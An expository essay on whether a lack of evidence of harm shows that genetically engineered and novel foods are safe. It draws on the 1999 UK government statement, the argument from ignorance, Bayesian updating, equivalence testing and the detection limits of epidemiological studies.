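# Does "No Evidence of Harm" Show That Engineered Organisms and Novel Foods Are Safe?

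## What it means to say that a novel food has no known harms

Genetically engineered foods reached the shops in the 1990s, and the companies, scientists and officials who defend them often say that eating them has no known harms. Critics answer that a lack of known harm does not show that the foods are safe. A paper on genetically modified (GM) food and public health, published by the British government on 21 May 1999, illustrates the problem. In it, Liam Donaldson, the Chief Medical Officer, and Robert May, the Chief Scientific Adviser, compared the processes of genetic modification with events in nature and in conventional plant breeding. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, quotes their conclusion that there was "no current evidence" to suggest that the process "is inherently harmful".

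That claim is narrow because it concerns a process, and a process with nothing inherently wrong with it can still occasionally produce a bad product. The word "current" also leaves room for later findings. In the same week, the Royal Society warned against general conclusions about whether GM foods are harmful, in a review of disputed experiments in which rats ate engineered potatoes. It said each food needs its own assessment.

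Many readers went further than Donaldson and May had. In the UK House of Commons, the minister Jack Cunningham quoted their conclusion and added a claim about products, that there was no evidence to suggest any GM food on sale in the country was harmful (Hansard 1999). A few minutes later Peter Atkinson, an opposition MP, welcomed the two scientists' assurances that the GM foods on the market "are safe". Newspapers also went from no evidence of harm to safety. Farmers Weekly's *Government set to approve GM crops* (1999) had already reported, within a few lines, that a paper found no evidence of harm and that the government was about to declare the foods "safe to eat and grow". The Independent's story on the day was headlined *GM foods ‘are not dangerous to eat’* (Arthur 1999).

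Donaldson and May based their confidence on the rigour they found in existing tests of individual GM foods, as well as on the lack of evidence of harm. But they also wrote, as quoted in Times Higher Education, that "nothing can be absolutely certain in a field of rapid scientific and technological development." They asked ministers to consider a national surveillance unit, which would have monitored levels of cancer, diabetes, allergies and foetal abnormalities over several years, according to Arthur (1999) in *Fury over 'GM foods are safe' advice*.

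### Engineered organisms and novel foods

An engineered organism is a plant, animal or microbe whose genetic material someone has changed by laboratory techniques, including gene transfer and gene editing. Most of the older literature says "genetically modified" or "transgenic". International food standards speak of "modern biotechnology", which Codex Alimentarius' *Codex principles and guidelines on foods derived from biotechnology* (2003) limits to techniques that overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination and that traditional breeders do not use. (The Codex Alimentarius is the food code of two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization.)

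A novel food is a food or ingredient without a substantial record of consumption in the place where it is sold. Engineered foods are one kind, as Donaldson and May described them, though some laws regulate them separately. Insect flour, which need not involve engineering, is another kind in countries where people do not eat insects. Foods that look familiar can also be made using engineering. Comstock reports in *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods* that by the late 1990s American producers made 80 to 90 percent of their cheese with chymosin, a milk-curdling enzyme, from a genetically modified source.

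To move a gene into a plant, a laboratory typically loads it into *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that inserts DNA into plant cells, or delivers the DNA directly, and then grows whole plants from the cells that took it up. The new DNA is usually inserted at a random place. Codex Alimentarius' *Guideline for the Conduct of Food Safety Assessment* (2003) warns that the insertion may disrupt or silence an existing gene, activate a silent one, or change how active a gene is, and that high levels of an enzyme may alter the plant's metabolism and the compounds it contains. In gene editing, an enzyme such as Cas9 cuts the organism's own DNA at a chosen sequence, and the cell alters the DNA there when it repairs the cut, though the enzyme sometimes cuts similar sequences elsewhere too. Conventional breeding also causes unintended changes, because a cross reshuffles thousands of genes at once. FAO's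 *Health and environmental impacts of transgenic crops* describes a conventionally bred potato with excessive levels of the plant's natural toxins, and a celery, bred to resist insects, that gave a skin rash to people who harvested it with bare hands.

### Hazard, risk and safety

The Codex Alimentarius defines a hazard as an agent in food, or a condition of food, with the potential to cause an adverse health effect. Risk depends on how likely and how severe the effect is. Every potato contains some of the toxins that made the bred variety dangerous, so the hazard is always present, but at ordinary levels the risk is small. Specialists can use the phrase "no evidence of harm" about either hazard or risk. A chemist who finds no new toxin in an engineered potato has learned something about hazards, while an epidemiologist who finds no extra illness among the people who eat it has learned something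 about risk.

On this view, safety is a matter of degree. Biofortified's *Prove GMOs are safe* (2015) responds to frequent requests for a paper proving GM crops safe by noting that no such paper exists for organic bananas or conventional peaches either. Scientists can, however, compare the risk of one food with the risk of the alternatives. Food regulators have a practical reason to agree. According to the Codex guideline, few foods have ever been through a full scientific assessment, and many contain substances that standard safety tests would probably show to be harmful. A rule that admitted only foods with no hazards would therefore exclude many ordinary fruits and vegetables.

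In a written answer on 10 May, Cunningham had told Parliament that the draft of the Donaldson and May paper reported no evidence of any *greater* risk to health from approved GM foods than from conventional ones (Hansard, 1999). This is a weaker claim than "safe", since conventional food may carry risks of its own. It is also easier to check, because a laboratory can measure differences between two potatoes but not how far either one is from perfect safety.

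Regulators apply that idea through comparative assessment, which the older literature calls substantial equivalence. The assessor judges a new food by its differences from a familiar counterpart that is assumed to be safe. Under the Codex guideline, the assessor starts with descriptions of the new plant, its parent, the organism that donated the gene and the modification. The assessor then examines any new proteins for toxicity and allergy risk, compares the levels of key nutrients and natural toxins with those in the counterpart, and considers new metabolites and the effects of processing. If a difference raises a concern, it is studied further. The assessment is expected to conclude whether the new food is as safe as its counterpart, but under the guideline, it does not guarantee "absolute safety".

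The comparison is only as good as its baseline, and the baseline food is itself considered safe because it has no known harms. According to Codex Alimentarius' *Foods Derived from Modern Biotechnology*, the level of safety that society accepts for many foods reflects their history of safe consumption. Few people ever tested the ordinary potato, for example, but people ate it for centuries and noticed no serious trouble when they prepared it properly. An assessor who measures only chosen nutrients and toxins may also miss a change in some other compound, and FAO reports that some critics therefore want methods that profile the whole food. Tim Yeo, who spoke for the opposition in the 1999 debate, called substantial equivalence "seriously flawed". May later called it "a good starting point" in The Grocer but said that all novel foods needed more research, engineered or not. The guideline also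 calls it a starting point, so the disagreement is over how much work should follow.

### Four meanings of "no evidence of harm"

BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013) reproduces an essay by the physician R. S. Braithwaite, who wanted colleagues to stop writing "there is no evidence to suggest" because the phrase is "ambiguous while seeming precise". Braithwaite observed that there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street prevents deaths, because nobody has run the trial. In medicine, the phrase may mean that studies have proved a treatment useless, or that studies are inconclusive or do not exist. When applied to harm from food, it can mean at least four things.

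In its weakest sense, "no known harms" means that nobody has looked. Yeo asked in the Commons about a scheme, approved the year before and since dropped, to collect supermarket data on what people ate and compare it with health trends. Four years later the GM Science Review, an expert assessment for the UK government, still reported "no epidemiological monitoring of those consuming GM foods", in a passage reproduced in *GM Science Review Deeply Flawed*, by the campaign site GMWatch. "No evidence of harm" therefore meant little more than that nobody had gathered the figures needed to tell whether GM foods had slightly raised the rate of some common disease.

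A second possibility is that people looked with weak methods and found nothing. By the time FAO wrote, many millions of people had eaten engineered maize, soybean and oilseed rape without any observed adverse effects. This is some evidence of safety, because somebody would very likely have noticed if a food made people violently ill within hours. But FAO adds that long-term effects are difficult to detect, partly because foods themselves vary so much, and that not enough is known about the long-term effects of most traditional foods either.

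Sometimes people have looked for harm with strong methods. Chemists know the main toxins of the potato and can measure them, so if an engineered variety has much more of them than its parent, a competent analysis will show it. FAO reports that tests of the GM foods then on the market found no increase in the known allergens and toxins that the tests covered. This is good evidence about those substances, but it has no bearing on a compound that nobody thought to measure.

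The most informative claim quantifies what the search has excluded. A large enough study might show, at a stated level of confidence, that fewer than one person in a thousand has an allergic reaction to a new protein. Readers then know that a reaction in, for instance, one person in five thousand remains possible, and can decide whether that is tolerable. Cunningham gave the Commons no such figure.

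The same sentence can express all four claims, and the British statement of 1999 combined several of them. Tests supported it on known toxins in approved foods, but there was almost no evidence on slow effects on the population's health, which is presumably why the statement called for a surveillance unit. Such a slow effect is a hidden risk, meaning a kind of risk that can be described but that searches so far would probably have missed. An unknown risk is of a kind nobody has described, so nobody has searched for it specifically.

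### The argument from ignorance

Logicians call the step from missing evidence to a firm conclusion an argument from ignorance. Cummings sets out two forms of it. Let P stand for a proposition, ~ for "not", and KP for "P is known to be true":

- ~KP, therefore ~P
- ~K~P, therefore P

Someone could argue that a food is not harmful because nobody has shown that it is, or that it is harmful because nobody has shown that it is not. If nobody has ever tested the food, both premises are true, yet the conclusions contradict each other. A lack of proof is therefore not a reliable guide in either direction by itself. Anyone who relies on it needs something more, such as a reason to think that a harm would have been discovered.

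The CAUL OER Collective's open textbook *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance* illustrates the inference to safety with an imaginary pesticide maker who declares the product safe because the customer has no evidence that it isn't. Supporters of engineered food sometimes come close to this. BioWorld's account of the 2003 GM Science Review describes people on the pro-GM side who took the absence of harmful effects to date as grounds for a "clean bill of health". The economist Marc Bellemare gives a more careful version in *Statistical Inference and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013). He writes that no serious scientific study has shown GM foods to be harmful to health, and that this, combined with the economics of scientific publishing, makes "a crushing pro-GMO argument". If journals and careers reward researchers who find a harm, the absence of such findings is stronger evidence of safety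 than it would otherwise be.

Opponents make the reverse inference when they treat missing proof of safety as a sign of danger. Comstock, a philosopher who came to support GM crops after years of opposing them, complains equally of critics who make unsupported claims that the technology will ruin the world and of promoters who say it will feed the world. More often, though, opponents conclude only that nobody should sell a food yet. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British conservation charity, took this position in 1999. Its conservation director said in edie's *UK Government announces new biotech measures* that there could be no commercial release of GM crops "until their environmental safety is proven", which the charity thought could not happen before 2003.

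A demand like that is a rule for action, and the logic of the fallacy does not settle whether it is a good rule. Comstock illustrates the difference with an example. A wild-haired man bursts into a room and shouts that one doughnut, on a rack of many dozens, causes cancer. Nobody has reason to believe him, but with so many identical doughnuts available, it is sensible to take another one. A person can avoid the doughnut without believing it is dangerous. But the advice depends on having plenty of other doughnuts, and Comstock also worries about poor children who might benefit from crops with added vitamins or resistance to disease.

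Absence of evidence of harm can be evidence of safety, because some searches would very probably have found the harm if it existed. Cummings accepts the inference from "no evidence" to "not so" where the relevant body of evidence is complete enough and somebody has searched all of it. After the 2003 review, the director of the Soil Association, which campaigns for organic farming, argued that absence of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, in a statement that appears in GMWatch's *More on science review* (2003). The association cited BSE, a cattle disease that infected people after officials had for years found no evidence that it could. The argument is right about weak or missing searches, and BSE is a fair example because of its long incubation, but the argument is too strong as a general rule.

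## When a failed search for harm is evidence of safety

The dispute between the Soil Association and the supporters of GM food comes down to whether anyone would have known by 2003 if the foods did harm. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote about arguments from ignorance for more than thirty years, turned that question into a premise. Applied to a food, Walton's reconstruction of the argument is:

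- If the food were harmful, we would have evidence of it.
- We have no evidence that it is harmful.
- Therefore, the food is not harmful.

Logicians call this form modus tollens, and it is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) also gives a version with the opposite premise, that if the claim were true we would *not* have evidence of it. In that version, we would lack evidence of harm even if the food were harmful, so the lack of evidence does not show that it is safe. The two versions differ only in whether they assume that we would have evidence of a harm if there were one.

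One of Walton's examples is the argument that quintozene, a fungicide, does not harm people because nobody has ever proved that it does. As Wagemans explains in *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), Walton thought this reasonable because scientists had run experiments on the chemical, so the conclusion rested on positive knowledge as well as on ignorance. Without the experiments, the argument would not support its conclusion. The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst were stricter. They held that when somebody fails to defend a claim, the opposite claim still needs its own defence. By this rule, a chemist could say after a failed search that nobody has shown quintozene to be harmful, but not that it is harmless. Wagemans finds that the two approaches lead to much the same conclusions about actual cases. The stricter rule has the advantage of leaving room for a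 neutral position, which the newspapers ignored in 1999 when they turned "no evidence of harm" into "safe".

Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, objects to Walton's wording that a true claim "would be known to be true" because it doesn't specify who would know it or why. Hinton's own premise is that, if the claim were true, it would be reasonable to expect reliable evidence of it to be available to us. One question is then whether such evidence is missing, which can be hard to settle when the two sides disagree about what counts as reliable. For example, people who trusted the 1999 experiments on rats and engineered potatoes did not accept that there was no evidence of harm. The other question, which Hinton thinks most disputes depend on, is whether it was reasonable to expect evidence. Answering it requires examining how the search was done, because the form of the argument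 can't settle it.

### Closure, search and coverage

Cummings calls a sufficiently complete body of evidence a closed knowledge base, and a search of all of it an exhaustive search. Either condition can be met without the other. A reviewer who reads every study of a food that has been on sale for six months has searched exhaustively, but slow harms have not had time to appear. In other cases, the evidence may be sufficient but not fully searched, as when hospitals hold decades of useful records that nobody has analysed.

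Cummings gives an example in which she thinks both conditions held. In 1987, Brown and colleagues finished a 15-year study of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease, in France, and also reviewed the world literature on it. They found no sign that people catch it from sheep with scrapie, a related disease, and concluded that scrapie does not pass to humans. Fifteen years is short for a family of diseases that can incubate for decades, but the inference is stronger because people had lived alongside infected flocks for more than two centuries before the study began.

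BSE appeared in British cattle in November 1986, and officials were soon saying there was no evidence that it harmed people. This was true, but human cases would not have shown up yet even if many people had caught the disease. In January 1994, Kenneth Calman, then Chief Medical Officer, said there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused CJD. In October 1995 he repeated the reassurance but added that surveillance had to continue for some years because of the long incubation, which amounted to admitting that the evidence was still incomplete. Five months later the government told Parliament that BSE had passed to humans.

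Officials had also reasoned that because BSE resembles scrapie, and scrapie does not infect people, BSE would not either. But scrapie is a different disease, so even a good search for human cases of it did not test whether BSE could infect people. A developer who cites the ordinary potato's long safety record in support of an engineered potato makes a similar inference, which is why comparative assessment also examines the differences between the two.

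Most people never search for harms themselves. A shopper who thinks "if this cereal were dangerous, I would have heard" is relying on doctors, regulators and journalists to look and to report. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists five conditions from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account of when this kind of reasoning is reliable. A source must follow the subject, and its coverage must be reliable. It must have had enough time to discover and report any harm, and it must not have reported any. The shopper must also be someone a report would have reached.

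A British shopper in 1999 could reasonably think that all five conditions held for a food that makes people violently ill within hours. They did not hold for a small rise in cancer, because the surveillance unit that Donaldson and May had suggested did not exist. The shopper heard of neither harm, but that was evidence only against the violent illness. News of a harm may also have to pass from a local doctor to a national agency and then to a newspaper, and it can get lost at any step. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats Goldberg's coverage as a special case of Walton's idea of closure, one with very little exchange of arguments, as here, where the shopper questions nobody.

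It is unclear how often a knowledge base is closed. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) remark in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that closure is rarely a justified assumption in the real world. Hinton disagrees, arguing that a teacher with a signed attendance list can safely assume that anyone not on it missed the class. But such a list is complete because somebody set out to make it complete, and nobody can draw up a complete list of a food's effects. Hinton also denies that drawing a conclusion from a complete list is an argument from ignorance, because no information is missing. Some information about a food is always missing, so closure is a matter of degree, and probability theory is better suited to degrees than a pair of conditions that either hold or fail.

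### The argument in terms of probability

Oaksford and Hahn argue that the textbook examples of arguments from ignorance are weak rather than unsound. The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them has the same structure as some good scientific reasoning. It is weak because no available test would be likely to detect a ghost, and because ghosts were improbable to begin with. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) applies the same analysis to a test of whether a drug is toxic. The analysis also applies directly to food.

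Let H be the hypothesis that a food causes some particular harm, and let E be a search result that shows the harm. The expression P(E | H) means the probability of E given that H is true. This is the detection probability, which Hahn and Oaksford call sensitivity. P(E | not-H) is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the search would show a harm that does not exist. P(H) is the prior probability, meaning how probable the harm was before the search. Bayes' theorem, an elementary result of probability theory, then gives the probability of harm after a search that found nothing:

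P(H | not-E) = P(not-E | H) × P(H) / [P(not-E | H) × P(H) + P(not-E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

The top of the fraction is the probability that the food is harmful and the search missed the harm. The bottom is that probability plus the probability that the food is harmless and the search found nothing. The fraction is therefore the share of clean results that come from harmful foods.

Stephens uses the theorem to prove that, under three assumptions, failing to find evidence always makes the hypothesis less probable. The first is uncertainty, meaning that nobody is already sure the harm exists, because no search would change the mind of someone who is. The second, which Stephens calls "genuine evidence", is that the sign people look for is more probable if the harm exists than if it does not, meaning that the detection probability is higher than the false-alarm rate.

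The third assumption is that people take account of everything they know, including how evidence comes to be present or absent. Stephens imagines looking for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Normally a lack of tracks is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, there will be none whether or not a bear came, so their absence is uninformative. Similarly, if a company publishes only its favourable studies of a food, a lack of reported harm is less informative. The rewards for publishing reports of harm, which Bellemare stressed, have the opposite effect because they make harm more likely to be reported. Interpreting a lack of reported harm therefore requires knowing which of these pressures is stronger.

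The model also shows why a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety if nobody has searched. A person who never looks at the snow will see no tracks, whether or not a bear came. The chance of seeing them is about zero either way, so the second assumption fails. In the formula, P(not-E | H) and P(not-E | not-H) both equal 1, so the probability of harm doesn't change. Stephens applies this to medicines, saying that if researchers have never looked for a drug's side effects, the lack of evidence is not even slight evidence that there are none.

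Stephens notes that the proof shows which way belief should move after a failed search, but not how far. Working out how far requires putting numbers into the formula. The proof also does not settle what to believe overall, since there may be plenty of other evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose experts give a new food a 10% chance of causing a certain harm, and the test for it has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 such foods, 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. A strong test, which detects 80% of the harmful foods, misses 20 of them. It also gives 45 false alarms and correctly clears the other 855 harmless foods. Of the 875 foods with clean results, 20 are harmful, or about 2.3%. A weak test, which detects only 10% of the harmful foods, misses 90 of them. It clears 945 foods in total, of which about 9.5% are harmful.

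The table gives the probability of harm after a clean result for several detection probabilities. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

| Detection probability | If the prior was 10% | If the prior was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 17% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 34% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 49% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |

A developer could truthfully announce that there was no evidence of harm after either the strong or the weak test, but the strong test would have cut the probability of harm by more than three quarters and the weak one by about a twentieth. It would take about 29 weak tests that found no harm to match one strong test, and only if their errors were independent. If every test ended after three months, they would all miss a harm that takes years to appear, and the later tests would add almost nothing to the first.

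The right-hand column shows why people can read the same study correctly and still disagree. After a clean result from the strong test, a critic who started at a 50% chance of harm should still put it at about one in six. The critic should be much less worried than before, and staying at 50% would mean not taking the test seriously.

Hahn and Oaksford argue that, for a wide variety of clinical and psychological tests, an argument from a positive result is stronger than one from a negative result. This is true of the strong test when the prior probability of harm is 50%. A positive result then makes harm 94% probable, while a negative one makes its absence 83% probable. When the prior is 10%, the negative result supports the stronger argument, because a positive result makes harm only 64% probable and a negative one makes its absence 98% probable. But the test adds only 8 points to that 98%,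 since the absence of harm was already 90% probable.

The prior is often little more than an informed guess, which is the main weakness of the method. Detection probabilities are easier to calculate, but they depend on how common the harm is. If a food causes a distinctive reaction in one person in a thousand, a trial with 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it affects one person in five thousand, the chance falls to about 45%, so the trial is a much weaker test for the rarer reaction.

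### Two slogans about absence of evidence

In a famous one-page BMJ note, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland (1995) warned against a common misreading of significance tests. In such a test, researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed if there were no real difference. By convention, they call the result significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time. People often call a trial that misses this threshold "negative", as if it had shown that there was no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there was one.

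Many trials are too small to show much. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials that were published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979 and found no significant difference. Only 30% of them were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Another trial, which compared two treatments for bleeding veins, enrolled 100 patients although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If the difference that doctors cared about was real, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a significant result. That is no higher than the usual false-alarm rate, so the trial belongs in the bottom row of the table above, where a clean result changes nothing. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their data were compatible with cure rates that differed by up to 20 percentage points.

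Counting the trials with significant results does not help either. Of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, only five had a significant result, but the combined data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Someone who went by that count would have rejected a treatment that saves lives. Many small feeding studies could likewise find no significant differences even if the food caused harm.

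Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, defends the opposite slogan in the essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007). His main example is Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, who supported the internment of Japanese Americans in 1942. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this was the most ominous sign of all. Yudkowsky objects that saboteurs might hold back for a while, but a lack of sabotage is still more probable if there are no saboteurs.

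This follows from the general rule that the prior must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the worked example, the strong test has a 12.5% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability of harm to 64%, and an 87.5% chance of a clean one, which would lower it to 2.3%. The weighted average is 10%, the same as the prior. So a critic who would treat a positive result as evidence of harm must treat a clean one as at least some evidence of safety. Likewise, a promoter who would have dismissed any positive result as a mistake cannot claim support from a clean one.

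Some of the essay's readers defended Warren by arguing that a lack of sabotage counts against disorganised saboteurs but may favour a disciplined group that is waiting for orders. This argument has some force, and it also applies to food. Suppose the 10% chance of harm consists of 8% for a fast-acting harm and 2% for a slow one. A short trial has a 95% chance of detecting the fast harm, but if the harm is slow, the trial has only a 5% chance of a positive result, which is its false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the total probability of harm falls from 10% to about 2.6%, but the probability of slow harm rises slightly, from 2% to 2.2%. The clean result is therefore good evidence that the food is safer than people feared, though it doesn't make slow harm any less likely.

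Altman and Bland's slogan is about whether a study has shown that there is no difference, which a non-significant result cannot do on its own. Yudkowsky's is about whether a failed search should change anyone's estimate, and it should, if only slightly when the search was weak. Yudkowsky accepts that "absence of proof is not proof of absence", and that a missing sign is weak evidence when the sign was never likely to appear. A fall in the estimate from 10% to 9.5% is consistent with both slogans.

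Altman and Bland also write that in public health one must ask whether absence of evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing. Their examples include pesticide residues in drinking water and BSE, and their note appeared in August 1995, seven months before the announcement that BSE had infected people. The legal theorist Tuzet (2015) separates the epistemic use of arguments from ignorance, which concerns what is true, from the practical use, which concerns what people should treat as true. Walton had combined the two, giving the example of someone who does not know whether a gun is loaded and prudently assumes that it is. Hinton replies that this person infers only that the gun *might* be loaded. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* defends a broader view, on which some arguments from ignorance are cogent even when the claim, if true, would not necessarily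 have come to light. However these arguments are classified, a regulator cannot use the formula for updating probabilities alone to decide whether a 2.3% chance of harm is acceptable.

### How to support "no harm larger than X"

A non-significant result does not show that a food is harmless, but researchers can design a study to show that any harm is smaller than some limit. In this approach, called equivalence testing, they first choose a margin, which is the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they can reject a larger difference. When only harm matters, they need to check only the upper end of the interval, which is called a non-inferiority test.

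Suppose researchers will accept a new food only if it raises the rate of stomach upsets by less than two percentage points. In a small trial, the observed increase is 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 3 to an increase of 4. In a large trial, the observed increase is also 0.5, but the interval runs from a decrease of 0.4 to an increase of 1.4. Neither result is statistically significant, so both trials would usually be called "negative". Only the large trial supports the claim that the food raises the rate by less than two points, because its whole interval is below that limit. If about a tenth of people have stomach upsets anyway, the small trial would need roughly 560 people in each group and the large one about 8,500.

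A still larger trial might give an interval from 0.2 to 1.2 points. The food would then have a statistically significant harmful effect and still pass the equivalence test, because the effect is real but smaller than the limit. Statistics cannot determine whether that limit was sensible.

The two kinds of test also place the burden of proof differently. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and a small or careless study will usually fail to reject it. A developer who wants a reassuring result therefore has little reason to pay for a bigger study. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the harm is at least as large as the margin, and the developer has to collect enough data to reject it.

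Martin Burton, writing for the health research organisation Cochrane UK, says that when a large body of evidence shows no detectable difference, doctors can conclude that a treatment does not work in practice, because any effect is trivially small, and that further studies are unnecessary. The same reasoning can support a claim of safety, but what counts as trivial may differ. A treatment that helps one extra patient in a thousand may not be worth having, but a food that makes one extra person in a thousand ill would harm 50,000 people if fifty million ate it. Altman and Bland say that the importance of looking for evidence against a suspected harm depends on how serious the harm would be and how widespread the exposure is.

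No equivalence test can support a margin of zero, because that would require infinitely precise measurement. Each test also covers only the outcome the researchers measured, and they cannot set a margin for a harm that nobody has described.

### When having no reason for a claim is a reason against it

People who defend a new food often say there is no reason to expect harm from it, for example because nobody knows of a way it could do damage. They are pointing to a lack of arguments for harm rather than a test that found no harm. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, work out when such a lack counts as evidence. One of their everyday examples is a person who leaves a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it dangerous.

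Eva and Hartmann treat the number of good reasons for a claim as an unknown that people can try to discover. They prove that finding no good reason makes the claim less probable if certain conditions hold. People must be unsure how many good reasons there are. A higher number must never make the claim less probable or a failure to find any reasons more likely. If someone already knew the number, that failure must not change the claim's probability for them. Finally, there must be at least two possible numbers for which the higher one makes the claim more probable and the failure less likely.

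For instance, suppose a toxicologist thinks there are either no good reasons to expect harm from a new protein or three, and considers both equally likely. The probability of harm is 2% if there are none and 40% if there are three, so it is 21% overall. If there are three, a thorough review has a 50% chance of finding at least one. When the toxicologist does the review and finds none, the probability that there are three falls from a half to a third, and the probability of harm falls to about 15%. Without the review, the toxicologist would have found no reasons whether or not they existed, so the probability of harm would have stayed at 21%.

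Eva and Hartmann recognise that the argument can be turned around. If nobody has found a good reason to think the food harmful, perhaps nobody has found a good reason to think it harmless either, and counting only one of these failures ignores relevant evidence. They discuss a possible way out from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who held that claims that something exists differ from claims that it does not. People normally reject green goblins just because there is no good reason to believe in them, and nobody expects a separate proof that they do not exist. Eva and Hartmann call this asymmetry controversial but say that, where it holds, it is legitimate to consider only the arguments for existence.

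Unlike green goblins, harmful effects of foods are known to exist, as the toxic potato and the celery that caused rashes showed. There can also be reasons to expect safety, such as evidence that digestion quickly destroys a new protein. Someone who sees no reason to expect harm from the protein should therefore check whether there is any reason to expect it to be harmless. If nobody has studied either question, having no reason to expect harm is no better an argument for safety than having no reason to expect safety is for harm.

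## Hidden risks and unknown risks

A toxicologist who reviews a new protein and finds no reason to expect harm has considered only the harms that came to mind. Any remaining harm may be a hidden risk, which the searches so far would probably have missed, or an unknown risk, which nobody has described. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2005) illustrates the difference with an explorer entering an unexplored jungle. The explorer knows about tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess how likely they are to attack. The jungle probably also contains dangerous species that no biologist has seen, and for those the explorer cannot even guess. Hansson complains that risk analysts often treat new technologies like roulette, where a gambler can calculate every probability. He calls this habit the "tuxedo syndrome".

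Writers on risk use these terms differently. Nassim Taleb and co-authors, who argue against GM crops, call both hidden and unknown risks "hidden risks". Hansson writes about "unknown dangers", and others about "ignorance". Separate names are useful because a bigger or longer search can find a hidden risk or rule it out, but nobody knows what kind of search would reveal an unknown one.

### How a describable harm escapes notice

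The simplest reason researchers miss a harm is that it is rare. Suppose a food causes an immediate, unmistakable reaction in a proportion p of the people who eat it. The chance that none of n people reacts is (1 − p)^n. Researchers who see no reactions can reject, at 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. The largest value they cannot reject is about 3/n (the "rule of three"), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

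If 3,000 people eat the food in a trial and nobody reacts, the true rate of reactions could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If 10 million people then eat it, up to 10,000 could react, though the true number may be zero. This upper limit assumes that the volunteers resemble the later customers and that the researchers would recognise every reaction. If they would recognise only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 500, or 20,000 people. Even if they would recognise every reaction, lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million volunteers, far more than any food trial enrols.

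A harm that adds a little to a common disease can escape notice even when it affects many people. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines 1,000 people exposed to each of three chemicals. Chemical A causes hepatic angiosarcoma in 0.5% of them. Almost nobody else gets this liver cancer, so doctors can identify all five victims. Chemical B raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%, and chemical C raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. B and C also make five extra people ill each, but nobody can tell which five. Hansson concludes that the effect of B would be clear in the statistics but the effect of C would not.

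He is too optimistic about B. About ten of the 1,000 people would get leukaemia anyway, and chance alone would produce 15 or more cases about 8% of the time. For C, chance alone would produce 105 or more lung cancers about 32% of the time. A study comparing exposed and unexposed people would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result for leukaemia, and about 58,000 in each for lung cancer.

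Some harms take years to appear. Engineered crops had been on wide sale for only about seven years when the GM Science Review came out in 2003, so a cancer that takes twenty years to develop could not have shown up by then. Enrolling more volunteers would not have helped, because the rule of three is based on how many people are studied, not how long they are followed.

Other harms affect only a small group. Broad beans are healthy for most people, but they can destroy the red blood cells of people who inherit a shortage of the enzyme G6PD. Suppose a new food endangers a group that makes up 1% of the population. A trial of 3,000 people would include about 30 members of the group, and if none of them reacted, the group's true reaction rate could still be as high as about 10%. Among 10 million customers, 100,000 would belong to the group, so the limit is again 10,000 reactions. A developer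 could correctly describe the overall risk as at most one in a thousand, even though it might be one in ten for people in the group. If the trial excluded children or people with chronic illnesses, it would set no limit on the risk to them.

### Risks too small to detect and too large to accept

Larger studies solve only part of the problem, because people who eat a food often differ from people who avoid it in income, smoking and much else, and a larger sample does not reduce the effects of those differences. Hansson's rough rule of thumb is that epidemiologists can reliably detect an excess risk only if it is at least about 10% of the background risk. The lifetime risk of dying from one of the most common fatal diseases, such as coronary heart disease, is around 10%. Even the most sensitive studies could therefore miss a food that caused fatal heart disease in one person in a hundred.

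Hansson compares this with the risks societies usually accept. Most proposals set the level of fatal risk too low to worry about at one in 100,000 or one in a million, and proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. A risk could therefore be a hundred to ten thousand times the accepted level and still go undetected. Hansson calls this difference the "ethical gap". If fifty million people ate a food all their lives, a risk of one in a hundred would kill 500,000, while a risk of one in 100,000 would kill 500.

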